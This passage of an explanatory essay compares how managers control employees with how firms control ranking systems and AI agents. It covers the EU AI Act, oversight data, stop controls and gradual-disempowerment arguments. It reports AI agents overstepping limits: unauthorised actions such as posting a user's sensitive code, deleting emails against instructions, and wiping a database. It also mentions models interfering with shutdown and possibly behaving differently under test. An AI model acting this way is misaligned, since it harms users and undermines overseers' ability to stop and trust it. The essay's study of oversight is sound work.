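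In an outage, the hospital loses the tool without anyone choosing to switch it off. If the tool depends on three services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, it will be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 for a single service. The hospital can probably wait a day or have recruiters read the applications. A benefits office with urgent claims may need a second vendor or enough staff to decide the claims by hand.

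### Provider and deployer duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns firms duties according to their role. As Baum and Laux explain, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the hiring example, the integrator is the provider of the tool and the hospital is the deployer. The vendor has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

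The integrator has the most duties. It must manage the tool's risks, test its accuracy, write instructions for use and monitor it after release. If the tool doesn't comply with the Act, the integrator must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the integrator and the authorities.

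The vendor must document for integrators what its model can and can't do. The Act also requires a written agreement between the integrator and the suppliers of the tool's components, covering the information and technical access the integrator needs in order to comply.

A deployer such as the hospital becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the tool or changes it substantially. It can also become one by ranking applicants with a general chatbot whose maker didn't intend it for hiring.

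The Act does more to make firms share information than to make them work together. A warning from the hospital has to reach people who can fix the tool, but the hospital can't set a deadline for the repair unless its contract allows this, and it may have no contract with the vendor. A national authority can order the integrator to correct or withdraw the tool, but the hospital may already have filled its jobs by then. The duties for hiring tools, like Article 14 on human oversight, don't apply until December 2027.

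### Open-weight models

An integrator can avoid some of this dependence by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once the integrator has its own copy, the vendor can't update that copy, withdraw it or take it offline. The integrator can put the same model back into service years later, or use it to rescore an old application when investigating a complaint.

But the integrator also has to maintain its copy of the model. Someone must run the hardware, fix security flaws in the surrounding software and add safeguards that a vendor might otherwise supply. A frozen model also goes out of date. If a new nursing qualification appears in 2028, the training data of a model trained in 2026 won't include it, and the model may score nurses with that qualification too low. The integrator can train the model further, but must then test the new version.

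It may also have less information about the model. The AI Act does not require the makers of many open-source models to give integrators documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Someone who has all of a model's parameters may still not know what data the vendor used or which tests the model failed.

A deployer can sometimes freeze a model without open weights. The Department of Defense had a version of Claude that Anthropic could not alter, but few hospitals could negotiate that arrangement. Open weights give smaller customers the same stability if they control the copy themselves. If the integrator holds the copy and the contract doesn't cover updates, the integrator can replace the model without telling the hospital.

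## Comparing the result with how managers control employees

The manager of a hospital ward can't see inside a nurse's head any more than she can see inside a hiring model, but most people would say she controls how the ward runs. If she can do that with limited powers, perhaps an owner can control a ranking system with limited powers too. The argument goes like this:

1. Managers can't read employees' minds, predict everything they will do or undo all their mistakes.
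2. Managers still control their employees.
3. So people can have control without holding all six powers in full.
4. Owners and engineers have at least as much power over a ranking system as managers have over employees.
5. So owners and engineers control the ranking system.

Managers' powers have these gaps. Managers control some outcomes of their employees' work more than others. A shop manager controls whether the shop opens at nine, but has much less control over whether an assistant is kind to customers when nobody else is there. Some managers lose control altogether. In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, brought down the British bank Barings by losing £827 million. He also ran the office that settled his trades, so he could hide the losses from his managers.

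Partial control can still reasonably be considered control. Chin and colleagues quote a management textbook that defines control as the process by which managers "ensure that the people they supervise implement their intended strategies". They add that people can control others indirectly, through constraints and incentives.

The claim that owners and engineers have at least as much power as managers is much weaker. Owners and engineers have some powers that no manager has. But managers also benefit from things outside the six powers, such as employees' loyalty and fear of dismissal, and these may make managers' partial powers sufficient.

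### Watching the work, measuring results or relying on values

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, points out that a manager can measure only what employees do and what results from it. The right form of control therefore depends on how well she understands the work and how well she can measure its results:

| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
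|---|---|---|
| She knows exactly how the work produces results | Watch the work or measure results (the Apollo moon programme) | Watch the work (a tin-can factory) |
| She doesn't know exactly how | Measure results (a fashion boutique) | Rely on shared values (a research laboratory) |

If everyone in a can factory follows the right steps, the cans will be right even if nobody inspects them. No one can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can check how far it has to mark down each buyer's leftover stock. A laboratory can't write rules for making discoveries, and it can't judge scientists by their results either, because it may take 50 years to appreciate a discovery fully. It relies on choosing scientists whose training has taught them to value the right things, which Ouchi calls "clan" control.

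All of these situations occur in a single feed. X's filter for blocked authors is like the tin-can factory, because an engineer can check that it works without reading anyone's feed. The trained model is more like the boutique's buyer, because engineers can't write down what makes a post relevant but can count visits and complaints.

A platform usually lacks both a good understanding of how its feed affects readers' long-term wellbeing and a good measure of that wellbeing. That leaves shared values as a means of control. A ranking model has no values, but its engineers do, so the owner can hire people who care about readers and will object to a harmful change. The OpenAI testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off gave this kind of warning, though the company released the model anyway.

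Ouchi argues that managers can control employees only if they can measure performance precisely or the employees largely share their aims. An owner who doesn't measure wellbeing and relies on a model trained to predict clicks meets neither condition. A manager in her position wouldn't control her staff, so here the comparison counts against the claim that the owner controls the model.

Ouchi also shows how a few people can control a great deal. At one parts distributor, 22 people bought about 100,000 items from 3,000 manufacturers, while about 1,400 people stored and shipped them. The buyers didn't have to study how each manufacturer worked, because they could ask several for a price and judge from the competing offers which was efficient. Platforms can similarly rely on competition when they auction advertising space, but no market price measures what a post does to its reader.

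### The right to decide and effective say

A manager may have the right to make every decision but make very few. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A superior who knows little about a decision usually approves what her subordinate proposes, because she might choose something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though she could overrule him.

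Suppose an owner wants to improve her feed, and the best change would be worth 100 to her. Her engineer prefers changes that use techniques he wants to learn, and on average his favourite is worth 60 to her. She has a 10% chance of learning enough to pick the best change herself. He has an 80% chance of learning enough to recommend his favourite. If neither knows enough, nothing changes. Leaving aside the cost of her time, she can expect:

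From her own choices: 0.1 × 100 = 10

From approving his proposals: 0.9 × 0.8 × 60 = 43.2

Total: 53.2

The engineer gets his way 72% of the time and the owner chooses 10% of the time. Her right to overrule him matters only when both know enough, which happens 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8). It is then worth 40 to her, so it adds only 3.2 to the total on average. An owner who says she can overrule anyone may have no more power than this.

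She could study the system until she had a 50% chance of knowing enough. If nothing else changed, her total would rise to 74 (50 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 60). But Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates put less effort into learning when they expect their superior to interfere. If the engineer's chance fell to 40%, the total would be 62, and she would lose more than half of the gain.

This problem doesn't arise with a ranking model, because its predictions don't get worse when someone might overrule them. An owner can therefore check a model as closely as her resources allow, provided her engineers don't lose interest. But she still almost never uses her right to change a placement, because the model has far more information about each reader. The gap between 100 and 60 also remains, though it now comes from the difference between the model's objective and what she wants, rather than from the engineer's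 own interests.

Superiors also learn less about each proposal when they supervise more people or have less time. When YouTube went from about ten ranking experiments a week to around 100, a reviewer working 40 hours a week would have had 24 minutes for each experiment instead of four hours.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring who has real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, while allowing for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Another sign is whom people try to persuade. If publishers who want more reach ignore the owner and lobby the engineers who set the weights, the engineers probably have most of the real authority.

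*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reviews 14 papers on how organisations divide decisions between people and AI, and reports that no formal model extends Aghion and Tirole's theory to AI.

### Rewarding only what is easy to measure

A manager who measures results has to decide how strongly to reward them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is happy to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them. The head can ask her to spend 20 hours on tested skills and 20 on encouraging curiosity. If he then offers a bonus for test scores, she earns more for every hour she moves to tested skills, and she might end up working 50 hours, all on those skills.

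Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is vital in a case like this, the best contract pays no bonus, even if the head can measure test scores perfectly. The result is extreme, since real teachers often care about curiosity and wouldn't abandon it completely, but it may help explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage. In the fast-food chains Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants usually got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee has a reason to look after the restaurant because she benefits if it becomes more valuable, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

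The limited resource on a feed is space. If a post that starts a quarrel takes one of the 35 places, one fewer is left for more informative posts. An objective that counts only comments can therefore push out informative posts, much as Facebook's points did.

A fixed wage won't solve this problem for software, because a ranking system needs some objective or rule to order posts, whereas a teacher still teaches without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies suit software better. They suggest restricting activities that compete with work with hard-to-measure results, and giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An owner could limit runs of similar posts and reserve five places for posts that a separate team considers informative. She could also stop paying her engineers bonuses for time spent on the site. These steps would let her control what gets space in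 the feed, but not whether readers learn anything from it.

### Where software is easier to control

An engineer can test copies of a ranking model on 1,000 versions of the same reading history, but a manager can't do this with an employee, who would remember the earlier tests. The engineer can also record every input and prediction, and replace a faulty model everywhere much faster than a manager could retrain 1,000 clerks.

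These advantages are strongest while the model stays the same. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an artificial agent can change after someone delegates work to it. Employees change too, but rarely overnight, whereas if engineers retrain a ranking model tonight, today's 1,000 tests will have covered only the old version.

Another difference is that engineers can log everything a ranking model does without making it harder to control, whereas Ouchi warns that obvious monitoring alienates employees, who then need even more of it.

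A ranking model also does not pursue a salary or a promotion, but delegating decisions to it can still cause losses. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of delegating into three parts: monitoring the subordinate, the subordinate's own efforts to guarantee good behaviour, and the loss from decisions that the superior would have made differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this last loss remains even when software has no interests of its own, because nobody can specify an objective completely. For example, an AI agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them without solving anything. The software may also act on information that its user never saw and would have rejected. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda but can still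 behave in undesirable ways.

### Where employees are easier to control

A manager can ask an employee whether she understands why a task matters, and correct her if she doesn't. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that managers depend on such conversations, and on the training and shared habits through which employees learn an organisation's broader aims. An AI agent, unlike a ranking model, can answer such a question, but Baum and colleagues see no guarantee that talking to it will change how it tends to behave. They conclude that people have to make their aims explicit before the agent starts work.

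It is hard to write rules that cover every event. Ouchi describes organisations that write rules for about 90% of events and leave the rest to people in authority. An employee who meets an event that no rule covers can stop and ask her manager. A ranking system will return 35 posts during an earthquake, as it does on any other day, unless engineers have built in a check for such cases.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest using economists' work on incomplete contracts to understand the similar problem of getting AI to do what people want. Employment contracts leave many things unsaid, but custom, common sense and the courts help fill the gaps. Pay and the threat of dismissal also influence employees in situations nobody foresaw. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) contrasts the two cases in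 financial advice, where a client can influence an adviser through pay, but the adviser has to direct the AI system through its specification. An omission from the specification therefore matters more than one from an employment contract.

The law can also punish an employee who commits fraud, which gives her a personal reason not to do it. With a ranking model, the law can punish only the people and firms behind it.

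Employees usually make mistakes more slowly than a program does, and separately from one another. Suppose 1,000 clerks each decide ten benefits claims, and each clerk has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. On average, 50 clerks will get 500 claims wrong, and the others may notice that their answers differ. If one program decides all 10,000 claims and has a 5% chance of containing the same mistake, the average number of wrong decisions is still 500. But the program will get either all 10,000 claims wrong or none, and no differing answers will reveal the mistake. A welfare agency can recover from 500 wrong decisions much more easily than from 10,000.

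Employees may also refuse an order or report it. This makes them harder to control, but it protects other people from their employer. If an owner ordered staff to manually hide criticism of the owner, some of them might tell a journalist. A ranking system could hide the same criticism without those staff, and only the few engineers who changed it might know. Software can therefore give an owner more control while making the public less safe.

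### Leading people and leading AI agents

Some evidence suggests that people who are good at leading other people are also good at leading AI agents. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six human teams and solve six puzzles with AI teammates. In a typical puzzle, a leader and three followers had to work out why a machine had failed. Each had some clues that the others didn't, so the leader had to draw out the followers' clues and then decide on an answer.

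People who led human teams well usually led teams of AI agents well too. After correcting for noise in the scores, the correlation was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was still 0.69 after the researchers allowed for skills such as typing speed and solving puzzles alone. Good leaders solved 53% of the problems and poor ones 10%. With both kinds of team, the better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, without writing more words. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion tended to do better with people but not with AI agents.

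This is good evidence that the skill of getting information from cooperative teammates carries over. But the teammates only shared clues and the leader made the final decision, so the experiment didn't test whether she would notice an agent taking a harmful action or could stop one that ignored her. Weidmann and colleagues also say they have yet to compare their test with leaders' success in real jobs. The results have little bearing on ranking systems, since an owner can't improve a feed by asking its model better questions.

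### What managers take for granted

The economist Robin Hanson uses a similar comparison to argue that more capable AI need not be harder to control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he points out that economists' models of delegation usually assume perfectly rational subordinates, and that superiors in these models typically lose only a modest amount to them. He imagines a 12-year-old monarch who needs helpers to run the kingdom, and doubts that cleverer helpers would leave the child worse off.

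Stuart Armstrong replies in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that real child monarchs have lost everything to the people who ran their kingdoms. Edward V of England was 12 when his protector took the throne as Richard III, and was probably murdered. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its 10-year-old king 36 days into his reign. These cases don't show how often this happened, or that cleverer advisers were more dangerous. But they support Armstrong's main point that Hanson's comparison assumes institutions or rivals strong enough to stop subordinates from abusing their power.

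Managers routinely rely on such institutions. A hospital can hire a nurse it has never met because a licensing body has checked her training, her colleagues may report her if she harms a patient, and she can lose her licence. Without these safeguards, the hospital would have much less control, even if its managers were just as skilled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that management structures built for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI agents, and leaves open whether firms should manage agents the way they manage people.

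The comparison with managers shows that an owner can control some of what a feed does without understanding all of it, predicting everything it does or being able to undo every mistake, but not that any particular owner has that control. An owner who relies on the comparison should be able to say what replaces the licensing body, the colleagues and the threat of losing a licence. Tests by outsiders could replace the licensing body, and a monitoring team that doesn't report to the feed's engineers could replace the colleagues. Threats can't deter a ranking model, so the threat has to apply to people who can change the feed.

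## Applying the checks to autonomous AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser, an email account or a company's database, to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no approval of each step. Firms have partial control over ranking systems largely because a feed makes billions of small, similar choices inside one company's software. Engineers can try a change on a million people, measure the result and restore the old version. An agent may do a job only once, on another firm's computers, and a mistake may be expensive. The six powers still apply, but some of the tests must change.

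### Understanding how an agent did the work

Agents can leave a record of their steps in ordinary words, which makes them look easier to understand than ranking models, but the record may be too long to be useful. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) describes five cooperating agents that answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

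Someone who checks only the answer can miss a bad method. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. In one, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer passed. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

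They could also have changed the speeds of the other flies and run the agent again. If the answer had stayed the same, the agent must have ignored those flies. Engineers can test a feed in the same way, and the test doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its work, which Passi and Singh consider poor evidence. But someone has to know enough biology to think of the test. The laboratory's lead researcher described another error that is just as easy to miss. Some programming languages count video frames from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame and still produce a normal-looking graph.

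### Predicting with few repeated cases

Suppose a company has an agent move customers' records to a new database 50 times a year, and each move has a 2% chance of losing data. The company has a 36% chance of going a year without a loss (0.98⁵⁰). Even after 50 successful moves, it could rule out only error rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. A large platform can collect far more evidence than this about its feed in a second.

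A vendor can learn more by studying many customers at once or by running copies of an agent in a simulated office, but its results may not apply to a particular customer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 reported incidents and concludes that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on how much it does between the points where a person is involved. How much it does between those points also affects what people can know, see, stop and undo. Incident reports can't show how often agents fail, because nobody reports the uneventful runs. But they do suggest that a customer should test an agent on a copy of the customer's own data, with the permissions the agent will have in use.

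### Objectives given in words

The owner of a feed sets its weights, while the user of an agent usually describes what she wants. The user therefore chooses the objective herself, which readers of a feed can rarely do, and she can include limits that no engagement measure would capture, such as "don't contact my landlord". How the agent interprets her words depends largely on how the vendor trained it.

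The biologists disagreed about how much detail to put in their instructions. With a short prompt, the agent had to work out the method itself and did slightly worse. A long prompt could supply so much of the method that the agent's success would be weak evidence of its ability. Other scientists who relied on long prompts would also have to spell out every step, which would defeat much of the purpose of delegating the work.

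Agents often go beyond instructions that seem clear. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in several configurations and found that the agents did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one case, a user asked an agent to find out why some code wouldn't compile and let it consult a forum. The agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account and then reported the correct fix. Anyone who checked only whether the agent had solved the problem would have counted this as a success.

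Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others, though this doesn't prove that consulting the user caused the difference. The researchers built the tasks from known cases of overstepping, so agents may overstep less often in everyday use.

Users seem to want agents to ask more often. Of the failures that users reported in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 4.2% involved an agent taking an important or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 1.2% involved an agent asking unnecessarily.

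### Approving steps and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

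This is plausible, but people most often interrupted to provide technical information or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. The figures show that people steer the agent, but are weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

Newer evidence suggests that they usually wouldn't. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission. That could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

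An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. The difference is still very large. Combining the testers' decisions with the automated check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many customers. These customers no longer have to approve every step, but they now depend on a second program that somebody must control, which is the problem Ashby's law raises. They can still judge the agent's plans themselves. Users reject 39% of these plans, and correcting a plan can prevent many bad steps at once.

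### Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that she repeatedly tried to stop it remotely. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone". She had to run to her computer to stop it.

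Yue knew far more about AI than most users. She had tried the agent on a less important inbox, given it a clear limit and noticed the problem as it happened, but her only working off switch was out of reach.

Other users may have no clear way to stop an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using public information. Developers had documented a way to pause or stop 20 of them, but not four others that run autonomously. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individually. The researchers didn't test the controls, so some of the documented ones may fail, and some agents may have controls that their developers didn't document.

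Even a good stop button may be too slow to prevent damage. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database and the backups stored with it when a coding agent sent one command to its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. To prevent the loss, the firm would have had to act beforehand, by denying the agent access to live data or keeping a backup that the same command couldn't delete.

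Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But agents take many actions per task. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, though, and most do no harm. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, and Anthropic often couldn't see what happened afterwards.

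The people an agent harms may also have no access to it. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon agent that was supposed to fix a bug but took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The customers who lost the service had never used the agent, so they had no way to stop it.

A firm can test its off switch by having a supervisor stop an agent halfway through a realistic task, using whatever device she normally carries. The firm should time the stop and then look at the unfinished work. Unlike turning off a feed, stopping an agent can leave work half done. If the agent was paying 300 invoices, the firm may not know which suppliers it has paid.

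### Responsibility in teams of agents

Firms can divide a job among several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%:

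(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore couldn't meet both goals and had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software, so it missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. With two less capable models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points.

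The other programming task was to build a news recommender that attracted many views but showed little misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points on it, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a firm that has tested one agent, or a team on a different task, can't assume that its next team will behave the same way.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could act. Agents that were each responsible for one part of the sepsis software were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, discover that it missed patients and try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent. But for the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one model.

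Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write a safety document for the whole system and put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the software. With one model, the team's news recommender still scored 8 points below the single agent's. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and people could avoid some of these failures if they settled the conflict between the goals themselves. But an owner who controls a team's objective also needs to decide which agent is responsible for the combined result and test the team as a whole.

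### The hopeful extrapolation

Firms already steer systems without first having to work out how a neural network reaches its answers. Facebook reduced misinformation by removing the weight on angry reactions, Google found a way to predict how people would learn to ignore advertisements, and OpenAI replaced a faulty model within days.

Firms can use the same methods on agents. They can run an agent thousands of times in a simulated office before giving it a real account, and they can record its actions and limit its permissions. An agent can also ask for help, which a ranking model can't. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Vendors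 have a strong reason to improve their agents, since customers will leave if agents keep deleting their databases. On this view, incidents like Yue's are the early mistakes of a new technology, and firms will learn to prevent them without ever fully understanding the models.

This optimism depends on firms noticing the failures and having a reason to fix them. A company will notice a missing database within hours, but it may not notice if an agent's advice slowly makes thousands of managers less willing to hire older people. Platforms have a poor record with slow harms of this kind.

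Firms also need to survive their mistakes to learn from them. A bank can learn from an agent that sends ten payments to the wrong people, but it might not survive one that sends away most of its money. And tests have to predict what agents will do in real use. A ranking model can't plan around a test, but an agent might behave differently if it detects one. In some controlled experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. If that became common in more capable agents, experience with ranking systems would be a poor guide to controlling them.

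### The worried extrapolation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI system rebels. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence simply because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and satisfied. We tend to overlook this second kind of influence because every society so far has had it.

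Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A policy that reduces wages by 10% costs it 8% of its revenue. If AI does most of the work and wages supply only 10% of revenue, the same policy costs the government 1%. Officials would then have much less financial reason to avoid the policy, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Competition could push firms to stop having people check their agents' decisions, even if their owners would rather not, because a firm that keeps those checks may be slower and more expensive than its rivals. As companies replace workers, they can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their interests. The economy might grow quickly, so people could feel richer while losing the ability to decide what it produces. Eventually they might be unable to get even basic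 necessities. More reliable agents wouldn't prevent this and could speed it up, because firms would trust them with more work.

Social media feeds partly support this argument. Platform owners have found it hard to give up engagement even when they knew about harms, partly because of competition. But platforms still need human readers because advertisers pay to reach them. If agents did most of people's shopping, a platform might have less reason to care whether anyone enjoyed the feed.

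### What gradual accounts leave out

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one don't specify the social mechanisms by which people would respond to AI. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as wealth buying political influence, but leave out feedback that would slow it down, so they depict society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, and countries to adopt AI at different speeds. People may act well before AI has the feared effects, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. He doesn't find this especially reassuring, since he thinks the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions.

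The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do propose competition as a mechanism and consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that economic pressure would also weaken politics and culture, but they don't show that it would outweigh the opposition. The Dutch court order that made Meta remember users' choice of feed is a small example of successful resistance, though it covers one setting in one country. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition but doesn't show that it would succeed.

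The prediction that people will lose influence to AI fails if they remain necessary for much of the economy's most valuable work. It also fails if voters use the power they still have to tax AI profits, spread ownership or reserve some decisions for people, and competition doesn't undo those rules. The prediction also assumes that people couldn't regain lost influence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work to AI doesn't by itself disempower anyone who still has the right to decide, a way to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

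A city that uses agents to decide benefits claims could record every year how often officials overrule the agents, how long it would take to change vendor, and whether its staff could process a week's claims by hand. If the service kept improving while officials stopped overruling bad decisions and the city became less able to manage without its agents, that would be evidence that the city was losing control, even if nobody had complained.
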